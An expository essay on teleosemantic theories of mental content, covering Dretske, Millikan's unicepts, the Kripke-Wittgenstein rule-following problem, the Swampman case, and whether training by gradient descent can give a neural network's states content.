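Dretske traces new functions to learning within a single life. For example, a rat might get food for pressing a lever, but only while a tone is sounding. Before training, some state in the rat's auditory system already indicates the tone but doesn't make the rat press. Training strengthens the connection between that state and pressing, so the state comes to cause pressing because of what it indicated during training. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state, which now has the function of indicating the tone. If a squeaking fan later triggers the state when there is no tone, the state misrepresents and the rat presses without getting food.

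The rat's littermate may have the same auditory cells, but if it never learns to do anything when the tone sounds, its cells have not acquired this function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske maintained that only learning produces the kind of content that can explain behaviour, even after he seemed to drop learning as a general requirement for content.

Dretske's account has trouble with errors during training. A state indicates the tone, in his strict sense, only if the tone is certain to be present whenever the state occurs in suitable background conditions. If the fan sometimes set off the state while the rat was still learning, either the state did not indicate the tone or a squeaking fan makes the conditions unsuitable. Dretske needs a way to define suitable conditions without simply excluding the ones that cause mistakes.

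Millikan's derived functions and functions from learning usually coincide, because the ability to learn from rewards itself evolved. Garson and Papineau, who also think that learning can create functions directly, look for an exception in drugs. An unexpected reward normally releases dopamine in the brain, which strengthens the connections that led to the reward. Nicotine, alcohol and amphetamines release dopamine whether or not anything rewarding has happened, and so strengthen connections that lead a person to seek more of the drug. Garson and Papineau hold that these connections have acquired the function of getting the drug, and that this function does not derive from the normal working of the evolved system. Roloff replies that the connections do have derived functions, because the drug strengthens them roughly as a reward would. The two views seem to disagree about whether the connections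 succeed when a smoker lights a cigarette. They fail if they inherit the further function of securing something good for the body, but succeed if their function is to get nicotine.

Learning can select a state only after repeated trials, but a derived function can be present as soon as the evolved mechanism has made something new. This matters for human thought because people often begin to think about a thing after a single encounter, and often without any reward. Millikan observes in *What's inside a thinking animal?* that people want to know what Napoleon did after Elba, who won the last Boston marathon and why the sky is blue. Rewards for correct responses do not explain how people come to have thoughts about Napoleon.

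### One thing through many signs

Millikan's own explanation begins with a skill that people share with dogs. She imagines a reader who lives with a person called Bret and a dog called Rover. The reader and Rover can both recognise Bret from the front or back, near or far, in different lights, half hidden by a chair, or by voice through a thin wall. Rover also knows Bret's smell, and the reader knows Bret's signature and sense of humour. The patterns that reach their senses have little in common, but each carries information about Bret, and the reader and Rover can both treat them all as information about one individual.

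In that essay, Millikan uses the word "unicept" for the ability, but in her book *Beyond Concepts* (2017) she separates the ability from what it builds up. According to Bar-On's *Summary Notes*, a chapter-by-chapter guide that Millikan helped to edit, a unitracker is the mechanism that recognises different signs as signs of the same thing, and a unicept is the element in memory that links what the person has learned about that thing. Someone who sees Bret leave without a key, and an hour later hears Bret's voice outside, can work out that Bret needs letting in only if the same unicept links both pieces of information.

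Using the same mental name for someone each time is not enough to reidentify them. *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas* (Papineau and Shea, 2002), a review of an earlier book of hers, describes her example of Zak, a philosophy professor who has lost part of his memory after a stroke. Every morning he reads his doctor's name tag and says "Hello, Dr. Helm", but he never remembers meeting the doctor before. Even if he has the same type of thought each morning, Millikan denies that he can reidentify Dr. Helm, because nothing he learns on one day is available on the next.

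Conversely, people track many things without collecting information about them. A shopper may recognise lemons partly by their yellowness without having any thought about yellow. Her visual system also tracks edges to find objects, and she probably knows nothing about those edges afterwards. In Millikan's terms, such a system tracks sameness without a corresponding unicept.

A creature also needs a way to find out whether it is tracking one thing or mixing up several. Rover can find out by acting. A cat may turn and scratch him, while a rabbit may dive into the brush, so if he has learned to handle each successfully, he is probably telling them apart. Humans can do this too, but Millikan thinks they have a second method, which depends on negation. No bee can perform a dance that means there is no nectar in a certain place, so two dances cannot contradict each other. A person can look at an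 object and judge that it is square, then feel it and judge that it is not. She can tell from the contradiction that something has gone wrong before she acts on either judgement.

Agreement between different methods is evidence that they are tracking something real. If a substance seems to melt at the same temperature according to alcohol, mercury, gas and metal-expansion thermometers, there is probably one substance and one real quantity that all four instruments measure. Millikan suggests that comparing methods in this way allows humans to form unicepts of stars and dead emperors, and that other animals have only practical unicepts. She offers this difference as speculation, and her account of unicepts does not depend on it.

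### What a unicept is about

A unicept refers to whatever its unitracker has the function of tracking. Almost all unitrackers have derived functions, because they have no history of natural selection of their own. A newly hatched duckling, for example, has an evolved mechanism whose relational function is to set up a tracker for the duckling's mother. If the mother is a duck called Samantha, the mechanism has the function of setting up a tracker for Samantha, and the tracker has the function of tracking her. Selection favoured tracking mothers, and the duckling's own situation determines which duck its tracker is for.

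People do something similar with faces, though without a predetermined target. In Papineau and Shea's example, a person has a learning mechanism that exists because it enabled people to recognise faces. When she meets somebody new, the mechanism gives her a new ability whose purpose is to recognise that person's face. The ability keeps this purpose even if she later fails to recognise the face or mistakes a stranger's face for it.

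Millikan summarises the result by saying that a unicept is about whatever it has been collecting information about. In her 2017 discussion, a unitracker has the function of tracking whatever caused the brain to set it up, and also of continuing to track whatever has since been supplying its information. These are usually the same thing. A duckling finds its mother by following the first moving thing it sees. But when the zoologist Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow his boots, the two functions had different targets. In Millikan's view, what the goslings were tracking was equivocal from the start, so she does not conclude either that they were thinking about boots or that they were thinking about their mother and making a mistake.

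Two people can identify the same thing by methods that have little in common, as Helen Keller's writing about clouds shows. Keller was deaf and blind, and she learned English through words spelled in a touch code and then through braille. She could not recognise a cloud by looking up, as most people can, but she could recognise the word "cloud", and sentences containing it carried information about clouds that she could remember and use. For Millikan, hearing a true sentence is a way of receiving information, much as seeing or touching something is. Keller had a unicept of clouds because she had a place in memory for information about clouds and a way to recognise some of it.

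A person can acquire a new representation from a single encounter with a name. Papineau and Shea illustrate this with the African dormouse. A reader who had never heard of it now knows that it is a kind of animal and can guess what there is to find out about it, such as what it eats and how large it grows. She can start to collect the answers under that name. But a whole community could not have acquired the idea in this way. If everyone had only heard the word from somebody else, there would be nothing for it to be about, so the history of the idea has to include an actual dormouse.

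Keller's store of information was very different from a sighted person's, but both were about clouds. Millikan's *Reply to Nick Shea* describes the opposite case. Bing meets Tweedledee, and Bang meets Tweedledee's double, Tweedledum. Each observes and remembers exactly the same things about the man in front of him. Their stores of information match perfectly, but each is about the man it came from.

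This result is hard to explain if a thought refers to whatever fits the thinker's beliefs, because Bing's beliefs fit both brothers equally well. Adding a further belief, such as "he is the man I met on Tuesday", may not help, since Bing could forget when and where they met and still remember the man. The meeting itself, rather than a belief about it, more plausibly determines whom he remembers.

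If Bing later sees Tweedledum in the street and thinks that Tweedledee has taken up smoking, his belief is false. If he then meets both brothers for years without learning that there are two of them, his unicept will collect information from both and become equivocal. According to Bar-On's notes, Millikan sees no sharp boundary between these cases and no theoretical need for one. She describes a related change in a person who moves to a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes and taps, and who gradually comes to use one unicept for both liquids.

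Scientists can be in the same position as Bing. Before they distinguished weight from mass, their information about both went into one store, so their thoughts about "weight" had no single subject. The opposite fault is redundancy, in which information about one thing goes into two stores, as it did for people who did not realise that the evening star was the morning star. Such a person can, without being irrational, believe that the evening star is a planet and the morning star is not, because nothing in her memory connects the two beliefs. According to Papineau and Shea, Millikan holds that learning that the two are the same changes how the mind works, so that it treats two mental symbols as one, rather than just adding another belief about Venus.

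A unicept may also have no referent. Children collect what they hear about Santa Claus, and scientists once collected evidence about caloric, a supposed fluid that carried heat. In both cases, the collected material affects what people infer and do, even though neither Santa Claus nor caloric exists.

### How different stores can concern the same things

People manage to talk about the same things even if nobody shares a unicept and their stores and methods differ. Millikan attributes this partly to the world outside their heads. She asks readers to imagine a graph with a dimension for every property and a dot for every ordinary object. Most of the graph would be empty, because most combinations of properties never occur. Most of the dots would lie in clumps, one for rabbits and another for Gothic cathedrals, for example.

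A clump is a real kind if its members resemble one another for a reason. Rabbits are alike because they descend from common ancestors and live in similar conditions, and printed copies of Magna Carta are alike because printers copied the same text. Samples of water are alike because of their inner structure, wherever they come from. Millikan regards an individual as a similar clump, made up of the stages of one life. If Xavier knows Greek when someone first meets him, he will probably still know it at their next meeting, though he may be wearing different clothes.

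People who use different tests can still end up with the same referent. One person might recognise rabbits by their ears, another by the feel of their fur and a gamekeeper by their droppings. These tests all lead to rabbits because the properties they rely on occur together in rabbits. Each person then collects information that comes from rabbits, so each has a unicept of rabbits. They don't need a common definition, and Millikan doubts that children could get one from their elders. Children learn about 40,000 words in their first 14 years, and nobody has explained how adults could pass on 40,000 definitions that they cannot state.

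Other philosophers have appealed to experts to explain what a person's words are about. Hilary Putnam could not tell elms from beeches, but he held that his word "elm" was still about elms because he could rely on people who knew the difference. Papineau and Shea point out that Millikan's account does not require experts, provided that the thing itself has played the right part in the history of the idea. They also stress that many things can play this part. Sofas, sealing wax and sonatas are not kinds that interest chemists, but each has properties that occur together for a reason.

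Creatures need not all divide the world in the same way, because it contains far more real kinds than anyone tracks, and humans have a use for only a few of them. Two people who track rabbits have unicepts about the same kind, but a creature with other senses and needs could track kinds that humans have never noticed. Kinds also overlap, branch and lie inside one another. A child who has met only spaniels has been collecting information about spaniels, dogs and mammals. Calling something an animal helps her know what to ask about it, but does not obviously settle which of these kinds her unicept is about.

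### Shea's questions and Millikan's reply

Shea raised this problem of determinacy in his 2025 commentary on Millikan's work. On her account, people adjust their unitrackers by checking whether the resulting judgements contradict one another. Shea finds this plausible, but notes that psychologists have done little to test it. He also asks whether checking for coherence can make reference determinate enough.

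Coherence alone cannot determine what a unicept refers to. If Tweedledee and Tweedledum are exactly alike, Bing can mix up information about them for years without meeting a contradiction. *Beyond Concepts* does give coherence a smaller role. Rats like sweet things because sweetness has usually been a sign of calories, and a rat that eats something sweet without calories satisfies its liking but not the need that explains it. Similarly, Millikan thinks the human mind favours methods of tracking that produce coherent judgements because such methods have usually tracked one real thing. Coherence is then a fallible sign that a unicept has a single referent. What that referent is depends on what set up the unitracker and where its information has come from.

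This answer moves the difficulty to the mechanisms that set a unitracker's target, which would have to make the child's unicept a unicept of dogs rather than of spaniels. They might do so by relying on an assumption about what sort of thing she has met. But then, as Shea warns, a description would partly fix the referent, which Millikan set out to avoid.

Shea also doubts that real kinds can account for everything people think about, citing a particular shade of colour and a short-lived musical genre. Millikan replies that a genre is a real kind, because its pieces have many properties in common as a result of some musical elements going well together and composers learning from one another. This is convincing even for a genre that lasts only one summer, since copying can give the pieces common properties without making the genre last. But if there were only three or four pieces, there would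 be little to learn from one about the next.

She replies that colours are properties, not kinds. This is consistent with her theory but leaves Shea's question largely open, because it does not say how a thought comes to be about one exact shade. She gives part of an answer in her book, where she holds that the human perceptual system provides fixed points for the basic colour words, and that people learn properties along with their contraries, so that judging a surface to be red rules out its being green. But many shades lie between the fixed points. If a person's boundaries between shades all moved slightly, the same exclusions would hold and that person's judgements would be just as coherent. The answer also ties colour categories to human eyes and brains, so a creature with a different visual system might have different colour categories.

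The exchange also led Millikan to clarify, or perhaps soften, her view of concepts. In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), she wrote that there are no empirical concepts, meaning concepts of things that people learn about through experience. In her 2025 reply to Shea, she writes, "I’m not claiming that there are no such things as concepts", and adds that she does not want to replace them with unicepts. The two statements are compatible if they concern different things. In 2017 she rejected a mental item that many people share and that comes with its own way of fixing what it refers to. In 2025 she accepts something closer to a shared understanding of a word, so that two people who both use a word and understand each other exactly probably share a concept. Her emphasis did change, though, because her first post in the same exchange has a passage headed by the question of why one should replace concepts.

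Her claim that nobody can share a unicept is also more modest than it may sound. In the reply, Millikan says that two people could have identical unicepts but could not have one unicept between them. The claim cannot rest only on the fact that people recognise things in different ways, because a person keeps the same unicept of Bret after learning to recognise Bret's handwriting. Bing's and Bang's unicepts have the same stored information but different referents, and Millikan leaves open whether the two men have the same concept.

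## Whether a representation that nobody shares can be wrong

When Bing mistakes Tweedledum for Tweedledee, Millikan's theory implies that he is wrong, even though nobody shares his unicept and perhaps nobody will ever find out. Many philosophers have doubted that an individual could have a standard of correctness that nobody else shares. Their doubts mostly go back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) and Saul Kripke's 1982 book about it.

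### The diary

Wittgenstein imagines someone who wants to keep a diary of a certain sensation. The diarist cannot define the sensation in words, so he concentrates on it and writes "S", hoping to give the sign a meaning. Later he has a sensation and writes "S" again. The entry is correct only if this is the same kind of sensation as before, but nothing determines what counts as the same kind except his impression. Whatever seems correct to him is therefore correct, and Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to talk about correctness here.

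*Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* reduces this reasoning to two premises. Any language must allow a difference between being right and seeming right, and a private language cannot, so there cannot be a private language. The first premise is hard to deny, since it is much the same as requiring that a representation be capable of error.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, the diarist's problem starts on the first day. He attended to something and made a mark, but it is doubtful that this established any way of using the mark. If it didn't, he has nothing to remember, accurately or inaccurately, so he can't reply that he relies on his memory as everyone does. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. On the entry's reading, philosophers who argued for decades about whether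 memory is trustworthy enough misread the argument.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's version of the problem doesn't depend on sensations. Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she is using "+" as she always has, she should answer 5, because until now she has meant "quus" by it:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
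- x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic grants her perfect knowledge of her past behaviour and her own mind, and asks which fact makes it true that she meant plus. Her earlier sums do not make it true, because both rules give the same answer for every sum she has done, such as 21 for 7 + 14. She may have given herself a general instruction, for example to count out two heaps and then count them together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as he reinterpreted "+", and can do the same to any instruction that explains the first one.

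A popular answer is that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems with this answer. One is that some numbers are so long that she would die before she could finish reading them. She has no disposition to add those, so her dispositions also fit a function that differs from addition only for such numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it will never get there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. Adding them with that brain would hardly show that she is disposed to add them now, just as beating Magnus Carlsen at chess with it would hardly show that she has the potential to be world champion.

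People are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determined what he means by "+", he would mean a function other than addition and 28 would be correct, so there would again be no difference between seeming right and being right. The third problem is that dispositions concern what someone will answer, while meaning seems to concern what she should answer.

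According to the solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, no fact about an individual determines what he means. People are entitled to say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with the community's often enough. It is then hard to see how a representation that nobody shares could be wrong, since nobody else has anything to compare it with. But this solution may undermine itself, because it is itself a rule about when to say that Jones means addition, and if no facts determine what accords with a rule, none determine what accords with this one.

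### The hoverfly

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) agrees that past behaviour, instructions and dispositions all fail to determine which rule someone means, and relies on purposes instead. To mean plus is to have the purpose of following a certain rule, and a wrong answer fails to achieve that purpose. People put some of their purposes into words, but words need interpreting, so the most basic purposes must be ones nobody has formulated. Millikan argues that these are biological purposes, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood.

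Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He does not fly straight at a female, but sets a course that will intercept her. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them from roughly the same distance, 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at a constant 30 to 35 metres per second squared. From these figures, the geometry gives a rule that the biologists Collett and Land found hoverflies conform to:

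- turn = angle of the target's image from the centre of the retina − 1/10 of the image's angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees

If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, the male hoverfly subtracts 10 from 60 and then 180 from the result, which gives a turn of 130 degrees. Millikan calls this rule proximal because it concerns only the image in the fly's eye. Following it is how he follows a distal rule, which is to catch any female he sees.

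Male hoverflies also chase pebbles, midges and distant birds. A male therefore conforms very reliably to the rule "chase everything that makes an image about half a degree wide", and much less reliably to the rule about catching females. But no hoverfly ever left descendants by chasing birds, and Millikan holds that a male's purpose is to follow the rules his ancestors conformed to in ways that explain why the mechanism spread. When he chases a bird, he follows the proximal rule correctly but fails to follow the distal rule about catching females. Both rules apply even to a blind male, who has no disposition to follow either. If the wind happens to blow a male round to the right heading, he conforms to the proximal rule only by accident.

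Millikan then invents a counterpart to quus, the "quoverfly" rule. It matches the proximal rule, except that a male following it does nothing if the image crosses his retina in a certain direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. If no female ever passed an ancestor in that way, the quoverfly rule fits every successful chase in the species' history. If hoverflies also have a blind spot for those velocities, it fits their dispositions as well. Following it is still not their purpose, because no ancestor ever caught a female by doing nothing. A male that does nothing because of the blind spot falls short of the standard, even if every other male does the same.

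### A standard for one individual

All male hoverflies have the same rules, but a learned rule can belong to a single animal. If a rat falls ill within a few hours of eating something, it will later avoid anything with that taste, though not foods that only look the same. Suppose a rat eats soap and falls ill. Its inherited rule and this event together give it the purpose of not eating anything that tastes like soap. Perhaps no other rat has ever had this purpose, but this rat still breaks its own rule if it eats soap again.

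The rat may also be wrong about soap. Millikan holds that even if an infection made the rat ill, it still has the purpose of avoiding soap, although this does not serve the further purpose of avoiding poison. Her theory of content suggests that the state behind this avoidance represents soap as poisonous. If so, the state is false, even if only this rat has it and the rat never discovers its mistake.

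Millikan thinks human meaning works similarly, but with much more abstract inherited rules for forming concepts. Those rules, together with ordinary schooling in arithmetic, give people the purpose of adding. She leaves psychologists to discover the rules. This is a big gap, because nobody has stated the rules that would lead a child from a few hundred sums to plus, whereas biologists can state the hoverfly's rule as a formula.

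She also argues that agreement with a community is the wrong standard for truth. In jackstraws, a player has to pick up one straw without moving the others, and whether another straw moved does not depend on what anybody thinks. Someone who plays chess by unusual rules can learn the usual ones, but she can still lose. In the same way, a person can use every word as her neighbours do and still say something false.

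### Unshared but open to investigation

Wittgenstein's argument concerns a language that only its speaker could possibly understand, because its words refer to what only the speaker can know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not mean to rule out a diary in a personal code, which others could in principle decipher, or a person alone on an island since birth who invents signs for the things there.

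The rat's aversion to soap is like the coded diary. A biologist who knew how rats learn, and what this one ate before it fell ill, could work out what the aversion is for without having anything like it. Similarly, a witness to Bing's first meeting would know which brother his unicept is about. Even if this evidence disappears and nobody can ever find out, whether the representation is correct still depends on what happened.

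Millikan therefore avoids Wittgenstein's argument rather than refuting it. She agrees that nobody can set a standard just by attending to something inwardly. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she and Kripke both think people mean plus for reasons outside their own minds. Kripke's Wittgenstein finds those reasons in the community, while Millikan finds them in history. Chemero, in *Ruth Garrett Millikan*, says her wider target is "meaning rationalism", the view that thinkers can tell just by thinking whether their thoughts are meaningful and whether two thoughts have the same meaning. Rejecting this view means accepting that people may be badly mistaken about what their own thoughts are about.

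Wittgenstein considers a diarist who writes "S" whenever he has a particular sensation, and who discovers with a pressure gauge that his blood pressure rises each time. The sign now has a use, but its meaning is public, and it might mean only that his blood pressure is rising. Teleosemantics can easily explain how "S" could be wrong in this case. If he keeps using it because it has correctly warned him of rising blood pressure, then an "S" written while his blood pressure is steady is wrong, however the sensation felt.

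Claudine Verheggen, developing an idea of Donald Davidson's, argues that a thinker needs other people, because a thinker must be aware that she could be mistaken and can gain this awareness only by talking with someone else about a world they share. This may be true of human thought, but an animal can be mistaken without being aware that it could be, as a hoverfly is when it chases a pebble. Verheggen could reply that hoverflies do not think, but then the disagreement would be about which states count as thoughts.

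### Whether a history also fits more than one rule

Kripke's sceptic might say that the same problem arises for Millikan's appeal to selection. If the quoverfly rule fits every past success, it is unclear why selection favoured following the hoverfly rule instead. Millikan's answer, like the usual reply to Fodor about the frog, is that selection depends on what explains the successes, not just on what fits them. The quoverfly rule's exception is irrelevant because the explanation of how hoverflies caught females is no weaker without it.

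This answer assumes that the exception really makes the rule more complicated. Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" shows why someone might doubt that. A thing is grue if it is green before a certain time and blue afterwards. If a language had basic words for "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", its speakers would have to define green as a colour that switches from one to the other. Millikan admits that she assumes a real difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, and says that it is not her job to defend it.

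David Lewis defended a similar assumption. He argued that quadding (applying the quus rule), unlike adding, is not going on in the same way when the numbers get big, so it is less natural and less eligible as a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Boghossian's objection that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. The encyclopedia also suggests that Lewis's view makes it mysterious how people know what they mean by "+", since they do not work it out from facts about naturalness.

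Millikan can accept the point about knowledge, because she denies that meaning has to be obvious to the thinker. Boghossian's objection does not affect the hoverfly, because its success has a physical explanation. The proximal rule works because of how fast females fly, how fast males accelerate and the geometry of their paths, and none of this changes at 500 degrees per second. A sceptic who insisted that it does would be doubting scientific explanation in general.

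Arithmetic is harder. Learning to add is useful partly because a heap of 68 and a heap of 57 make a heap of 125, and heaps don't start combining differently at 57. But nobody will ever count heaps as large as the numbers Boghossian has in mind. For those numbers, Millikan has to say that the simplest rule is the one that explains people's past success, so she does need a notion of simplicity that applies to mathematical functions. Excluding artificial rules also doesn't settle whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "food", since both are natural enough.

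### Whether a function says what ought to happen

Kripke held that the relation between what someone means and what she goes on to do is "normative, not descriptive", but a history of selection seems to provide only a description. Teleosemanticists mostly accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A gland that secretes nothing is malfunctioning, but it does not follow, without a further premise, that anything ought to happen. David Hume warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is" in this way. In one of Millikan's examples, a rat that falls ill after eating corn acquires the purpose of avoiding corn, even if it will starve without it, yet it would be odd to say that the rat ought to starve.

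But misrepresentation doesn't require an "ought" of this kind. Whatever makes it true that the woman means plus must make 125 correct and 5 incorrect, as almost everyone accepts. Daniel Whiting defends the stronger claim that meaning also prescribes what she should do, while Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject it. A fuel gauge that points to E when the tank is full is wrong, even though gauges have no duties. A descriptive norm can also differ from what usually happens, since most of the things a hoverfly chases are not females.

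An "ought" can still come from a person's aims. If the woman wants to keep using "+" as she has before, she ought to answer 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports that Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only this conditional "ought" in mind. If so, Millikan needs to provide only the standard of correctness.

Other readers take Kripke to require that meaning guide a speaker and justify her answer from her own point of view. An evolutionary history that she has never heard of cannot be her reason for answering 125. This objection suggests that Millikan's account of human rule-following is incomplete. It does not show that an unshared state cannot be wrong, because hoverflies and rats do not need reasons. Millikan's best reply is that reasons must run out. If the speaker always needed a reason for applying a rule in one way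 rather than another, she would need a further reason for applying that reason in one way rather than another, and so on, and she would never add 68 and 57.

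## Whether training gives a machine the right kind of history

A hoverfly can be wrong about a pebble because of how its ancestors caught females, and a rat can be wrong about soap because it once fell ill after eating some. A trained neural network has no ancestors and doesn't learn from eating, but a training process has repeatedly corrected it. Whether this history could give its states content depends on what history contributes to content. Philosophers have mostly approached that question by imagining a creature with no history.

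### A duplicate with no history

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical replica of him. Nobody designed the replica, which philosophers call Swampman, or copied it from Davidson. Swampman goes home to Davidson's friends, who notice no difference, even when he talks about philosophy.

On a selected-effects theory, none of Swampman's parts has a function. The organ in his chest pumps blood, but no earlier pumping explains why it is there. So according to most teleosemantic theories, his brain states have no content. If he makes the sounds "it's raining", he is neither right nor wrong about the weather. Many people find this very hard to believe. Davidson introduced Swampman as a possible objection to his own theory of content, which was historical but did not rely on functions, and which had the same consequence.

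On these theories, Swampman lacks states that are true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. His brain still has the same wiring and chemistry as Davidson's, so a neuroscientist could predict his movements in the same way.

Swampman has a machine counterpart. A trained network amounts to a long list of numbers, and a random number generator could in principle produce the same list. The randomly generated network would answer every question exactly as the trained one does, but on most teleosemantic theories only the trained one could have states with content.

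### Replies to the Swampman objection

Neander argues that the intuition about Swampman comes from misapplying a generally reliable habit of inference. Nothing in nature is as intricately organised as an eye unless selection has shaped it, so people are usually right to infer a function from such organisation. Swampman's eyes are the exception, because selection did not shape them. She thinks the same habit leads people to credit him with thoughts.

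Someone could accept this about eyes and still resist it about thoughts, because of consciousness. Many philosophers believe that whether a person is conscious at a given moment depends only on her physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman is conscious if Davidson was. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it seems to him that something is red, and this already looks like a state with content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Dretske held that consciousness does not depend only on a creature's present physical state, while Neander and Papineau hold that a creature could be conscious without having any states with content. Neither reply is comfortable, but the difficulty arises only for a duplicate that is conscious, so it gives no reason to attribute content to the lucky network unless that network would be conscious too.

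Millikan and Neander also compare thoughts with water. In 1700, nobody knew that water is H2O, so a person could easily have imagined water made of something else. Such water is impossible, because to be water is to be H2O. Similarly, people can imagine a Swampman with thoughts, but there could not be one if having thoughts consists in having the right history. Biologists already recognise kinds that depend on history. A kitten is a certain cat's offspring because of where it came from, and no other animal could become that cat's offspring by resembling it. The comparison with water shows that the intuition that Swampman could have thoughts need not be decisive, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong. Chemists had independent evidence about water, and teleosemantics would likewise need independent support.

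Papineau is willing to grant that Swampman would have thoughts. He takes teleosemantics to be a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, and no Swampman exists. Peter Schulte objects that if there could be thoughts without selection, it is hard to maintain that having a thought simply is having a state with a certain history of selection. Other critics argue that cases like Swampman's actually occur. Some machines seem to be very simple examples. Developers usually start a network with random numbers, and if there are only one or two of them, the network will sometimes work well by luck before any training. Papineau could reply that such a small network would not have thoughts anyway, but he could not say that such cases never occur.

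Some philosophers keep the link between content and function but remove or reduce the role of history. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's heart therefore has the function of pumping from the moment he appears, because pumping would keep him alive. Nanay adds that a state that directly guides action represents whatever the organism would benefit from having it indicate. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. His theory keeps some role for history, since the population that determines what is regular may extend into the past, but it depends on history much less than historical theories of function do.

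Both theories are harder to apply to a machine than to Swampman. A network has no offspring, and it doesn't starve if it gives bad answers. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suggest looking for an AI system's equivalent of survival, but they offer this only as one option and don't say what the equivalent would be. Training, which some theories rely on instead, is at least a definite process.

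Shea's theory, on which learning and survival can create functions, implies that Swampman starts without content and gradually acquires it. If he reaches for an apple, eats it and so survives to reach for another, his reaching and the brain states that guide it soon have a history of their own. The lucky network might never acquire content this way, because developers usually fix a network's weights before they release it. It could still acquire functions if people kept and copied it because its answers were useful.

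### Being optimised to reflect something

Abram Demski's forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* defends a version of the theory that gives biology no special place and holds that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. Gradient descent optimised the language model, people devised gradient descent, and evolution produced people, but Demski sees no need to include that chain in the theory. An attraction of this view is that it explains why an accurate map is about a town while the town isn't about anything, even though each carries as much information about the other. The mapmaker altered the map to fit the town.

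Demski first wrote that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because they are "well-understood as being optimized for map-territory correspondence". A reader, James Diacoumis, objected that nothing has optimised them. He argued that describing them as if something had means abandoning teleosemantics, since their content then no longer depends on a process that actually happened.

In reply, Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process in its past optimised it. It is structurally optimised if assuming that it serves a purpose lets us predict it well, whatever its past. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense.

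Gas atoms move through so many arrangements, in so many places, that somewhere they may briefly spell out "1+1=2". The expectation that gas will spell out sums is nearly always wrong, but it is exactly right for this patch of gas at this moment, so the pattern seems to count as optimised in the structural sense. Anyone who credits Swampman with thoughts on structural grounds therefore seems to have to say that the gas means something. Demski regards this as a choice between two acceptable definitions rather than a problem to solve.

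Diacoumis thinks he can credit Swampman with content but not the gas, because Swampman has a full set of working mechanisms that make and use his inner states, while the pattern in the gas has no producer or consumer. He admits that this may not settle which of several possible consumers determines what a state means. That is a serious gap, because historical theories settle it by asking which use of the state explains why the state exists. Demski also mentions a solution, similar to Shea's, that needs only the historical sense. On this view, Swampman's thoughts may be meaningless when he appears, but his brain will begin to optimise them as soon as he looks around.

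### How gradient descent changes a weight

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Suppose a network with a single weight, w, has to read the honeybee's dance. It multiplies the seconds of waggling by w to predict the distance to the nectar in hundreds of metres. Each second stands for 200 metres, so the right value of w is 2, but training begins with a random value, say 1. The first training example is a two-second dance for nectar 400 metres away.

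1. The network makes a prediction: 1 × 2 = 2, or 200 metres.
2. The training program calculates the loss, a measure of how bad the prediction was. Here it is the square of the error: (2 − 4)² = 4.
3. The program calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if w increased: 2 × (prediction − correct answer) × seconds = 2 × (2 − 4) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger w would reduce the loss.
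4. The program moves w a little in the direction that reduces the loss. With a "learning rate" of 0.1, the new w is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8.

The network now predicts 360 metres for the same dance, so its error has fallen from 200 metres to 40. The next gradient is −1.6, which raises w to 1.96 and cuts the error to 8 metres. A third step raises w to 1.992.

Large networks have billions of weights. At each step, the program takes a random selection of the training data and calculates a gradient for each weight by working backwards from the output. For a language model, the loss depends on the probability the model gave the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the opening of *Anna Karenina* as an example. Given the sentence up to "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the model learns to give "way" a higher probability.

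The history of these corrections explains why a network has its weights. Cappelen and Dever imagine a network called SmartCredit that scores loan applicants. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those human assessors had given. With different training data, the same starting network might have learned to guess people's politics or favourite films.

### Selection without a population

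In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave a standard recipe for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, the variation must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in these respects. Training a single network does not fit this recipe, because it involves no population and no offspring.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats a network's random starting weights as the missing variation and gradient descent as a force that selects among them, strengthening patterns that reduce the error and weakening others. This describes only part of what happens, because gradient descent also creates new values, whereas a sieve only sorts the stones poured into it. The value 1.96 in the bee-dance network, for example, was not among its starting weights.

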